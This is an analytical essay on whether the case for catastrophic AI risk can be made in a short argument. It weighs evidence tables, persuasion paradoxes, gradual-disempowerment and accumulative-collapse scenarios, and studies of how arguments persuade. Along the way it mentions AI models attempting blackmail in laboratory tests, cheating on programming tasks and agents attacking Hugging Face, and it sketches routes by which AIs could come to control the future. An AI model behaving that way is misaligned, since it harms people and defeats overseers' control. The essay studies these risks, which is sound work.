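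His treatment of long lists is less convincing. If a determined writer could have produced 43 reasons whether or not AI was dangerous, the existence of such a list is no evidence of danger, but the items on it can still be evidence. Prosecutors choose their evidence too, and fibres from Jones's clothes still count against him. Courts hear the prosecution's evidence and allow for its choices by giving Jones a lawyer, who presents what the prosecution left out.

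Matching the number of items is also much easier than matching their weight. Five independent pieces of evidence that each halve the odds would exactly cancel the five in the table and bring the probability back to 5%, but a hundred remarks that hardly affect the odds would cancel almost nothing. A tobacco company could no doubt have drawn up a long list of reasons to think cigarettes harmless. The 1964 committee rejected the two tobacco company studies for specific faults, but it included the two case-control studies that showed no significant link, so readers could see that it hadn't just picked the results it liked.

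AI Impacts offers a better example of how to guard against cherry-picking. In August 2022, it published a deliberately one-sided bibliography of works arguing that AI poses an existential risk (AI Impacts, 2022). In the same month, it published Grace's objections to the standard argument. A reader who has both can compare the strength of the two sides instead of guessing what the bibliography left out.

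Another of Zoellner's readers conceded that the arguments for doom are incomplete or bad, but thought the arguments for survival were equally so and, without any relevant observations, started from a probability of about 50%. But a lack of evidence doesn't make 50% a natural starting point, as Bertrand's paradox showed, and someone who gave every imaginable world-ending disaster a 50% chance would expect many of them to happen. The comment does show that weak arguments for doom aren't evidence of safety. They leave the prior unchanged, and the prior then needs its own defence.

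Zoellner answered that if someone thinks hard and ends up far from expert opinion but can't give the details, he will add that to his collection of bad arguments. Another commenter argued that priors are not arguments and are hard to turn into them. Even when a person formed their prior by hearing arguments, those arguments may not capture it. If Zoellner had to defend his own low prior to someone who started at 50%, the commenter said, his reasons might sound just as vague and unconvincing.

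That seems true of most people. An engineer who has seen many projects fail may distrust a new one without being able to say which failures made her suspicious. Her distrust may be well founded, but nobody else can tell without some record of how often she has been right. A prior formed this way also creates a risk of counting the same evidence twice. Someone who has reached 50% by reading arguments about AI for ten years can't use the same arguments again to get to 90%. Zoellner has to be careful about this too, because people who bet on prediction markets have also read arguments about AI.

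### Sequence and cluster thinking

In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed cluster thinking as a way to handle many uncertain considerations. In sequence thinking, a person divides a question into parts, makes a best guess on each, and accepts whatever the guesses imply together. Someone using cluster thinking considers the question from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the track record of similar ideas, and weighs their conclusions against one another. This method limits how much an uncertain perspective can count, however dramatic its claims. For example, an uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is 10 times as promising.

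Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker might estimate the good each does per dollar, then reduce the estimates to allow for mistakes. In his example, the reductions leave a quarter of the vaccination estimate and only 1/8,000 of the space estimate. The space estimate is still higher because the imagined benefit is so large. A cluster thinker counts that result as one point in favour of the space charity, but chooses the vaccination charity because its estimate is more reliable, it is a better organisation and it has more support from experts.

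Multiplying odds is closer to sequence thinking in how it handles extreme evidence. A single piece that supposedly multiplies the odds by a million will outweigh everything else on the list. A cluster thinker would suspect a mistake and not base the conclusion on that piece alone.

Karnofsky trusts cluster thinking for the final choice between actions. He claims that it leads to better decisions, not more accurate beliefs. A cluster thinker can choose the vaccines without any opinion about how likely space colonisation is. Cluster thinking can therefore help people decide what to do about a possible AI catastrophe, but not estimate its probability. A cluster thinker would give little weight to a case for an extreme measure that rests on a single speculative theory, however many future lives the theory puts at stake. They would be more favourable to a law requiring companies to report incidents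 like the one at Hugging Face, which makes sense to people who fear misaligned AI, people who fear criminals, and people who only want to know whether there is a problem.

He prefers sequence thinking for discussion and for understanding a subject deeply, because it makes assumptions explicit. He thinks the world needs more of it. So his view supports Chalmers's request, even if Bensinger is right about how people became worried.

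Karnofsky also describes a difficulty much like Bensinger's. He has seen intelligent people, when asked for their reasons, give a single unconvincing one, and he suspects that some of them were weighing many considerations they couldn't easily list. No doubt this happens, but a listener can't tell such a person from someone whose only reason is the unconvincing one.

His own experience is a reason not to dismiss long arguments too quickly. He says he at first resisted some effective altruists' views about which global catastrophic risks were most worrying, because the views seemed to rest on naive chains of logic. He later decided that people had researched them more thoroughly than he had realised. To persuade a cluster thinker, he recommends reducing the uncertainty in each step and finding arguments that reach the same conclusion from substantially different models of the world. Many of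 Yudkowsky's 43 reasons come from the same model, so they provide less independent support than 43 unrelated reasons would.

### What readers need in order to check such a case

Bensinger explains why the case for AI risk may not be a chain, but not why nobody could write it down. The evidence that smoking causes cancer also came from many separate studies, and the 1964 committee published that evidence and explained how it had judged it. Someone with a cumulative case about AI should likewise publish each piece of evidence, how much it changes the odds, how far the pieces overlap, and the strongest opposing evidence.

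Here is a very small example with made-up numbers. It starts from a 5% probability that people will permanently lose control of the future to AI, and each number supposes that the reader already knows about the rows above it:

| Evidence | Effect on the odds | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution "trained" people to spread their genes, but gave them other aims | × 2 | None yet |
| Leading AI models tried blackmail in laboratory tests | × 1.5 | Also suggests that training can produce unwanted aims |
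| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | × 1.2 | Resembles the laboratory tests |
| Developers train AI on human data and usually take small steps | × 0.5 | Weakens the comparison with evolution |

The numbers multiply to 1.8, which raises the probability from 5% to about 9%. Without the last row, it would be 16%. A reader who thinks evolution is no evidence about AI can replace the 2 with a 1 and get 4.5%, slightly below the starting point. Two people who disagree about the total can find the row they disagree on, which is what Chalmers and Barnett wanted from a list of premises. If, as Bensinger says, different people rely on different evidence, each can publish their own table, so no single one has to be canonical.

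Some evidence is difficult to share. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* says that people at MIRI think AI is hard to align largely for a reason Soares once gave, which is that he has found it hard in his own work on the problem. Nobody else can examine that experience, but it could still have its own row. If Soares thought it multiplied the odds by 5, the total in the example would go from about 9% to 32%, and a reader who didn't want to take his word for it could use 9% instead.

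## Whether a risk can be too complex for a short argument

Someone who has published all their evidence about AI might still say that the danger is too complicated for a short argument. They could mean that the harm would happen in a complicated way, that the evidence for it is complicated, or that no short argument could give anyone good reason to believe the danger is real. The third claim doesn't follow from the first, though people often infer it.

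Death cap mushrooms contain a poison that blocks an enzyme liver cells need to use their genes, and the liver fails some days later. Few foragers could explain this complicated mechanism, but the simple evidence that people who eat the mushroom often die is an excellent reason not to eat it.

An argument can be short even when the evidence for it is complicated, provided that someone trustworthy has gone through that evidence. The listener then has to take some claims on trust, so it matters what those claims are and who has checked them.

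### Bombs, carbon dioxide and chess

Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) defends him against the charge that he lacked imagination. The Hiroshima bomb brought together two lumps of material, each small enough for one person to carry. Nielsen thinks you need to understand a great deal about relativity, particle physics and exponential growth before it seems plausible that bringing them together would destroy a city.

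The main idea behind an atomic bomb can be explained briefly. When a uranium atom splits, it releases energy and particles called neutrons, which can split other atoms. If each split causes two more, the number doubles at every step. After 80 doublings, which together take about a millionth of a second, the atoms splitting at that moment weigh about half a kilogram. A schoolchild can check the doubling but has to trust physicists about how uranium behaves.

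President Roosevelt had to trust physicists too. Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned him about the atomic bomb in 1939 without telling him to become a physicist. As Nielsen points out, their two-page letter made specific claims about which materials would work, how a runaway reaction would lead to an explosion, why German trade policy mattered and what American institutions should do. Einstein's name no doubt helped, but other physicists could test the claims about uranium. The short argument was enough to justify an investigation, and Roosevelt set up a small committee. The enormous project to build a bomb came after physicists had estimated how much uranium it would need.

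The case for global warming has an even shorter core:

> Carbon dioxide lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the heat the Earth gives off. Burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide to the air. So the Earth will get warmer.

People could have written those sentences in 1900, but good scientists disagreed about whether they were right. Svante Arrhenius expected extra carbon dioxide to warm the Earth. Knut Ångström thought the gas already in the air absorbed nearly all the heat it could, so adding more would make little difference. He had overlooked the thin air high in the atmosphere, where extra carbon dioxide still makes it harder for heat to escape into space. Nielsen says the two men disagreed because they believed different toy models, meaning very simplified ones. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and the modern consensus formed in the 1980s and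 1990s.

The argument still takes three sentences, but decades of measurements and detailed models now give readers far better reason to believe it. They still have to consult the models to learn how much warming to expect.

In chess, you can predict who will win without predicting a single move. Chess organisations give players ratings based on their past results. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the usual formula for the stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is:

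expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A rating lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. Someone who could predict all the stronger player's moves would play just as well, so it makes no sense to demand the moves before believing that the stronger player will probably win. That prediction depends on the ratings, which players have tested in a huge number of games.

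This is a good answer to anyone who refuses to worry about superintelligence until they hear exactly how it would defeat humanity, but not to people who doubt that it would oppose us at all. A superintelligence also has no rating, because nobody has ever seen one compete with a civilisation.

A short argument about AI has less support than the other three. Roosevelt could rely on laboratory results, while readers today can rely on climate models and chess fans on ratings. Nielsen thinks the study of superintelligence is still at the toy-model stage, as climate science was in Arrhenius's day. He adds that better models may not help as much as they did with climate, since a superintelligence could do something decisive that nobody is clever enough to foresee.

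### Nielsen's persuasion paradoxes

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Nielsen describes three "persuasion paradoxes", his term for reasons it is hard to make a strong case about the risk.

Any route to catastrophe that people can describe in detail is one that people were clever enough to find, so it can't show what a superintelligence would find. Novelists have the same trouble when they write characters much cleverer than themselves. We can still say something about a superintelligence's limits. It won't break the laws of physics or prove that 2 + 2 = 5.

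A strong enough argument will also lead people to avert the danger. If someone had published a convincing argument around 1940 that nuclear weapons would set fire to the atmosphere, people would have been much less likely to build them, and the fire would probably never have happened.

Finally, the most convincing argument would be a recipe for causing the catastrophe. Clear instructions for making a cheap antimatter bomb would persuade nearly everyone that humanity was in danger, but they would also create that danger. Careful people therefore don't look for such recipes or share them. Nielsen once heard an AI investor complain that "doomers" never describe in convincing detail how things will go wrong. He understands the investor's frustration but thinks the vagueness is worth celebrating.

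When Nielsen published a talk as *Which Future?* (2026), he removed a section about particular viruses that could cause pandemics, although it contained only public information. He remarks that critics can dismiss a discussion of risk as too vague if it omits the details and as irresponsible if it includes them.

One objection is that anyone could use these paradoxes to protect any claim. Someone could say that a new card game will destroy the world, that no human is clever enough to see how, that a proof would make people ban the game, and that the details are too dangerous to publish. Nielsen partly agrees. He says the paradoxes would hold even if worries about AI were "total baloney", and that they make it just as hard to argue convincingly that the risk is low. So the paradoxes can't be evidence that AI is dangerous.

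Secrecy can affect how much the lack of a detailed scenario counts against the danger. Suppose you give a 20% probability to the existence of some cheap, easy way to destroy humanity. If it existed and nobody kept secrets, there would be a 50% chance that someone would have published it by now. Nobody has, so your probability should fall to about 11%. If careful people would have withheld it, so that the chance of publication was only 10%, your probability should fall only to about 18%. Secrecy can reduce how far your probability falls, but the lack of a published method should never raise it above the original 20%.

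The paradoxes are also a weaker excuse than they seem. A person can describe a plan that only a superintelligence could carry out, such as persuading every general in the world to change sides. And if people can already find a way to cause a catastrophe without help, that is a reason to worry about giving everyone a smarter assistant.

The paradox about averting the danger does even less to explain why strong arguments are missing. Scientists warned that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed to phase them out, and the worst damage never came. That didn't make the scientists' argument weak, because they had good evidence for what would happen if people kept using the chemicals. The paradox is a better reason to distrust unconditional predictions of doom than to excuse poor arguments for them.

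Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, but people can often explain a danger without explaining how to create it. Nielsen himself gives the example of mirror bacteria, which people might one day build from mirror images of ordinary molecules. Some scientists think that immune systems wouldn't recognise them and that many species would die out. Researchers who had been working towards mirror life explained the danger in the journal *Science* and publicly gave up the work. A reader can follow the point about immune systems without knowing how to make the bacteria.

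Even a hint about a danger can sometimes reveal too much. Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, told a writer that he knew of a bomb design so simple that he preferred to keep it to himself. After the remark appeared in a book, at least two people came up with plausible designs for home-made bombs. This in effect tested Taylor's claim, but at some risk to everyone else. It would be safer to show dangerous details to a few trusted experts, who could then say publicly whether the details are sound.

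Secrecy is relevant to only a small part of the argument from misalignment. Of the eight premises in its full form, the claim that superintelligent systems would win a fight with unprotected people is the hardest to support without giving dangerous instructions. People can usually publish evidence that training produces lasting aims, or that systems with such aims would refuse to compromise, without helping anyone build a weapon.

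Barnett and colleagues ask for this more ordinary kind of evidence. They want a theory that also predicts something about systems that come before superintelligence, though they say it would be unreasonable to demand proof from a superintelligence that already exists. Without such predictions, they argue, we could suspect anyone of anything. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but we would need some sign of it before taking the idea seriously.

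Yudkowsky and Soares cite examples such as blackmail in tests and cheating on programming tasks as evidence that AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that people blackmail and cheat too, so the examples fit "human drives" better. Neither side can be proved wrong unless they agree beforehand on what alien behaviour would look like. One reader of the essay objected that the drives needn't be alien, since a selfish human who became superintelligent would be dangerous enough. For the argument about risk, it would be more useful to predict how often AIs will act harmfully against instructions, and whether that will become more or less common as they improve.

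### Catastrophe without a decisive moment

Most of Nielsen's examples involve a weapon or a sudden disaster. Other writers think that AI could ruin humanity slowly, without any single event that people could point to as the cause. Even a slow disaster can sometimes be described in one sentence. For example, about 2.4 billion years ago, some bacteria began to give off oxygen, which over a very long time probably poisoned much of the life then on Earth.

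Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a slow disaster with many more parts. She contrasts "decisive" risks, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden catastrophe, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms build up. An accumulative catastrophe goes roughly like this:

1. Many different AI systems cause local harm, such as fraud, manipulation and job losses.
2. Harm in one part of society spreads to other parts that depend on it.
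3. The various harms make one another worse.
4. Society becomes less able to recover from each new shock.
5. A shock that it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

Her illustration takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Governments watch everyone, and when citizens resist, governments watch them more closely. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and people riot. They no longer trust the news or their governments, which makes it harder to restore order, and countries in crisis can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

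Here is the same idea in three sentences:

> AI will do many kinds of damage to economies, governments and people's trust in one another, none of it fatal alone. Each kind of damage will make the others worse and leave society less able to recover. Eventually, a shock that society would once have survived will destroy it for good.

This loses the examples, which matter because "make the others worse" is vague without them. The story shows how distrust could turn a power cut into a political crisis. But the story doesn't show that damage would spread faster than people could repair it, and everything depends on that. A very simple model makes this clearer:

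damage next year = r × damage this year + new damage

If people repair damage faster than it spreads, r is below 1. If it spreads faster than they repair it, r is above 1. With one unit of new damage every year, starting from none, the total is:

| r | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 16 | 57 | 1,164 |

When r is 0.8, the damage levels off at 5 units and society lives with it, but when r is 1.1, the damage soon grows out of control. A real society would need a much more elaborate model, but the three sentences and the full scenario would still have the same gap. Kasirzadeh leaves locating the critical thresholds to later work and acknowledges that researchers still have to develop models of the feedback and check them against history and experiments.

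She considers the objection that her account is too complex and unpredictable to be useful. She replies that its complexity is "a key advantage", because the world is complex and the account can help people decide what to monitor. That seems to be a good defence of monitoring. But realistic detail can make a catastrophe seem more probable without making it so, as the experiment with Linda the bank teller showed. And people can't watch for a threshold without some idea of where it is.

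Another objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is much more tightly connected, and she cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic does show that harm can spread fast, but most economies recovered within a few years, which suggests that r was below 1 for that shock.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that accounts like this one include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out the forces that would keep r down. He complains that they describe a society heading for disaster without meaningful opposition, when in reality people would notice what was happening, argue about it and organise. He slightly overstates the complaint, since Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and the citizens in her account do resist surveillance.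 But their resistance only provokes more surveillance, and Jedlička is right to ask why opposition should always fail.

His own remedy would make the account longer. He wants it to cover political movements and their opponents, differences between countries, and people's emotional attachment to AI. He also thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause social upheaval before the technology arrives. All this may well be true, but an account with so many opposing forces could fit almost any future, so it would be even harder to test.

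### Gradual disempowerment

Jedlička makes the same criticism of a 2025 account by Kulveit and colleagues, who call the danger they describe "gradual disempowerment". In this account, no AI has to plan a takeover, and there need be no collapse. People lose their influence a little at a time:

1. AI replaces people as workers and then as economic decision-makers, because it does the work better.
2. Governments that no longer need people's labour have less reason to look after their interests.
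3. AI produces more and more of what people read, watch and believe. Societies used to need ideas that kept people alive and productive, but that limit disappears.
4. People who have lost influence in one of these areas find it harder to defend themselves in the others.
5. Eventually they can't get their influence back.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi summarizes the risk in two sentences. People voluntarily give AIs more and more power until the AIs control the future and an ever-growing share of its resources. People probably won't survive that for long. He expects this to happen by default, even if developers learn to make AIs do what their users want.

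His version doesn't explain why people would keep handing over power. Three sentences leave enough room for a reason:

> AI will do nearly all work better than people, so companies and governments that rely on people will lose out to those that rely on AI. Institutions that don't need people will gradually stop serving them. By then, people will have too little money and influence to take back control.

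A short account of gradual loss of control mainly leaves out how the economy, politics and culture affect one another. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the risk as a flowchart in which AI becomes more capable, its use spreads, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. This version is easy to follow and could be tested, but it is also easy to answer, because governments could tax the AI companies and give everyone an income. Defenders of the longer account can reply that governments might no longer want to, and that AI-made culture might persuade people not to insist. The complexity helps the argument here because problems in each area explain why people can't repair the damage in another.

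*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed critique from an online forum, questions whether gradual disempowerment would take power from everyone. It grants that people would stop earning wages, but points out that some would still own companies and other investments and could live on the profits. Governments could also tax any income that AIs earned for themselves. AIs might produce most of the culture, but people with money would still choose what to buy. The critic can see how most people might lose power to a few owners and officials, but finds it much harder to see how the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the AI companies would lose it too. These few dozen people would have a strong interest in reaching an agreement, and they could ask truthful, superintelligent advisers to warn them.

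The critic complains that the account isn't concrete enough about this last step. The critic guesses that if AIs reliably did what people wanted, complete disempowerment would be about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Wealth and office don't guarantee lasting power. English landowners before the Industrial Revolution had most of the wealth and the best political connections, yet much of the new industrial wealth went to others. Kings who once ruled absolutely became figureheads. These examples are only a partial reply, because the landowners and kings lost out to other people, who wanted power. Someone who thinks that AIs could replace everybody without wanting power needs a further explanation.

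The critic sketches a scenario with about twenty leading AI companies in several rival parts of the world and hundreds of smaller firms adapting their products. Firms that give their AIs more freedom do better, even when the AIs sometimes pursue worthless aims of their own. People come to believe that this is fine, partly because the belief excuses what they are already doing. They prefer AIs that flatter them to AIs that warn them, and the minority who object lose ground because they are less willing to use the technology. The critic finds this scenario more convincing than expected.

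The story's added details make it less probable than the bare claim that everyone loses power somehow. But the critic had doubted that there was any plausible way for this to happen, and one plausible example is a good answer. To estimate how likely it is, we would also need to know how strong the competition would be and how hard people would find it to cooperate.

Some parts of the account can already be tested. If governments neglect people whose labour they don't need, countries that depend on oil revenue should treat their citizens worse than similar countries that depend on taxes from workers. Some oil-funded countries are brutal dictatorships, but Norway isn't, possibly because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. A careful comparison could show how much existing institutions protect people who have become less useful to the state, though it wouldn't settle what AI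 will do.

### When complexity is a good reason

People who say a risk is too complex for a short argument should be able to name what the short version leaves out and show where the longer one supplies it. Climate scientists can do this, because the three sentences about carbon dioxide leave out how much warming to expect, and their models estimate it. Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument can partly do it, because the longer account explains why the obvious remedies might fail, even if it doesn't cover the most powerful people in enough detail. The complexity of Kasirzadeh's scenario is a good reason to want the full version but not to accept its ending, since the full version also leaves out how fast society would recover.

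Nielsen's belief in "recipes for ruin" is a harder case. These would be cheap, simple methods that a small group could use to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nielsen thinks people will probably discover some eventually, but he says a detailed argument for this would mean "conveying an entire culture" and would be much longer than his essay. He suspects that physicists and chemists spend thousands of hours developing a sense of how much power is hidden in matter, and that most economists lack it.

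He may be right, and he says it is reasonable to demand more than the intuitions of a subculture. But outsiders can rely on an expert's intuition only if they have some reason to trust it. Nielsen once asked on Twitter what would happen if a single electron with unimaginably high energy hit the Earth, and even people with relevant expertise disagreed. An outsider who is told "you would need to be a physicist to see it" is in a much worse position than Roosevelt, who could ask other physicists to check the claims about uranium.

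Complexity should also make people less confident. In 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb that its designers expected to explode with the force of 6 million tons of TNT. As Nielsen recounts, the force was 15 million tons, because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would do nothing. They were outstanding scientists working from a well-tested theory. Nobody has a theory nearly as good about how society will respond to superintelligence, so anyone who finds the subject too complicated to explain briefly should hesitate to call either disaster or safety almost certain.

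## What experiments show about short and long arguments

How persuasive an argument is can differ from how well it supports its conclusion. A photograph of a diseased lung may get more smokers to quit than the case-control studies did, though the studies are much better evidence that smoking causes cancer. People who complain that the case for AI risk is too long are sometimes worried only that it won't persuade the public. Experiments can provide some evidence about whether it will, but not about whether the risk is real.

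### Five essays in 2016

In 2016, Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to read an essay and say how concerned they were about AI risk. The last digit of a reader's birth date determined which of five essays they got. Four argued that AI could be very dangerous. The fifth, a control, was about whether we live in a computer simulation. About 3,600 people took part.

According to Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, average concern rose by half a point on a scale from 1 to 10. The essays on AI had significantly more effect than the control, but their effects did not differ significantly from one another. A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained, although roughly 35% of the participants didn't answer the second survey.

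Alexander wasn't testing length, but Lyle Cantor, who wrote one of the essays, commented that his was about 20% as long as the others and only slightly less persuasive. This is weak evidence for brevity, because the essays also differed in style and content. After a month, Cantor's readers had also lost more of their extra concern than the other groups, which Alexander attributed to noise. One participant called Cantor's essay "long, wordy, and dry", even though it was the shortest of the four.

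The experiment could also have missed a fairly large difference in persuasiveness between two essays, such as a quarter of a point, which is half the average effect. Each essay had about 725 readers. If their ratings had a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they varied) of 2.5 points, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a difference of that size.

Participants also rated several steps in the argument:

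| How likely is it that... (1 to 10) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| people will invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| it will become superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| it will become superintelligent within one year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligence would turn hostile? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| a hostile superintelligence would defeat humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Some essays focused on particular steps, but none was clearly better at persuading people of those steps. Alexander suggests that readers who became more worried in general may have raised all their ratings together. If so, they weren't reasoning from the premises to a conclusion. Believing the premises didn't always lead to worry either. A commenter looking through the data found four people who gave the maximum rating to human-level AI arriving in the next hundred years, being hostile and winning, but rated their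 own concern at 1 or 2.

The readers in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment* were unusual because they had chosen to follow a blog known for long essays, and 60% already knew the debate fairly well. Alexander told them they could stop reading whenever they liked, because holding a reader's attention is part of being persuasive, but 70% finished their essay and another 22% read at least half. A less patient audience might have given up on the longer essays. The experiment also took place six years before ChatGPT appeared, so today's readers would probably start with different beliefs.

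### Ten short arguments and one about music

The ten arguments that AI Impacts published in 2024 are only a few lines each. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports polls that tested these arguments on about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially disempowered, read one argument, and estimated it again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points from 24%.

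The pollsters also wrote a dummy argument. They introduced it as a reason AI might threaten humanity, but it was only about how AI might contribute a lot to music production. Of the eleven arguments, it ranked third from the bottom at raising participants' estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. How compelling people say an argument is, then, is evidently a poor measure of how it changes their beliefs.

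The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. One reader of the results offered a good explanation. The argument says that experts give human extinction a probability of about 5%, but the median participant had started at 11%, so the experts' figure may have reassured participants. Readers on LessWrong, where AI Impacts also posted the arguments for a vote, disliked this one too, at least one of them because he distrusted experts whose forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive can move by 20 years when the question changes slightly.

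In the first, small round of polling, each argument came with a few counterarguments. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate and 7 raised it. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The longer, fairer text made people less worried, but length may not have been the cause, because the additions all opposed the argument and gave its critics the last word. A reader suggested following each counterargument with a reply, which would make the text even longer and might raise estimates again.

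The main round had only about 45 people per argument, so the ranking of the arguments is unreliable. AI Impacts calls the exercise "small and scrappy". Participants who answered with a slider also changed their estimates much more often than those who used buttons or typed a number, perhaps because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place.

### Texts for machine-learning researchers

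In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate eight introductions to AI safety from 1 to 7 on how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The researchers rated a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, himself a machine-learning researcher, highest and a talk by Carlsmith about his report on power-seeking AI lowest. In their comments, they said they wanted evidence and realism, and many disliked philosophy and any emphasis on existential risk.

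Length doesn't explain the ranking. The researchers watched 37 minutes of Carlsmith's talk, but they watched 48 minutes of Gates's talk, which came second. Gates's talk described interviews with AI researchers, so it was about people like them.

Readers who discussed *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* noticed the more serious problem that Steinhardt's posts barely mention AI risk, so people could agree with them without changing their minds about it. One commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read them and carry on as before. The study didn't ask whether anyone had changed their mind, so it shows only which texts researchers enjoyed and agreed with.

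Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured whether short readings changed people's minds. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. Each read one of four randomly assigned passages that took less than five minutes. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They became slightly more concerned, but the change wasn't statistically significant, and neither were the differences between passages. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so only a very large difference between passages would have been statistically significant.

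Long conversations may have a larger effect. Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks. When asked 5–6 months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, according to *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*. An interviewer can find out which step someone doubts and spend the time on that, whereas an essayist has to guess. But people are not very good at judging what changed their minds, and there was no comparison group. Someone who had become more skeptical of the risks could also have reported a lasting effect.

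### Tests with the public in 2025 and 2026

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered six subjects and were about the same length. Participants saw four at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to get them to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

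The study compares messages with one another, so it can't show that the messages about existential risk had no effect. Someone could find extinction quite likely and still think losing their job is a better reason to sign a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result to people's dislike of thinking about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth, and their lack of personal experience with a runaway AI. These are reasonable guesses, but the survey didn't test them.

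Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss films about other dangers, which are only an analogy for arguments about AI. *The Day After* (1983), a television film about nuclear war, raised public concern about an existential risk. They think it succeeded because people knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. A film also differs from a short written message in so many ways that its success is weak evidence about the effect of length.

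In July and August 2026, the firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show how they felt about each moment of what they heard. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then discussing the attack on Hugging Face, and only then describing future catastrophes. That order starts from what listeners already accept, as Yudkowsky advised. But focus groups are small, and a dial measures how people feel while they listen, which may not last until the next day.

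Even a few minutes of exposure can make people more concerned, by their own account. In a pilot experiment described in *Effective AI Outreach*, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79% reported that they had become more concerned. This probably overstates the effect, because asking people whether they are now more concerned encourages them to say yes.

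Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people for probabilities instead. Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising common objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of about 180 people there, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their average probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Those who knew least about the subject changed most:

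| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The bottom row represents only two people who changed their minds. Still, an argument that persuades newcomers may do little to persuade people who have heard it before, and Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have gained more from the objections.

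The newcomers' confidence in their own estimates also rose more than anyone else's, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. People who raised their estimates tended to become more confident, and Kestin and Soares treat that link as a sign that these people had really updated their beliefs. The link could equally mean that an hour with a persuasive speaker makes people overconfident.

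An hour-long event at Harvard raised estimates by 6 points and a few lines of text from AI Impacts raised them by about 1, but we can't conclude that longer arguments work better. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with "everyone dies" in its title, and there was no control group. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. Nobody filled in a survey after the short talk that took up the first 13 minutes, so that talk alone might have produced the whole effect.

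### Whether to simplify the pitch

Campaigners can't wait for better experiments before choosing how long to make their arguments. *The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay* warns them against shortening an expert's argument, because this keeps the expert's concepts and often the wrong details. A friend of its author made a poster to explain the difference between AGI and narrow AI, which does only one kind of task. Someone who saw it thought an AGI was an AI that makes a chess AI. Showing one system doing many different tasks would have worked better.

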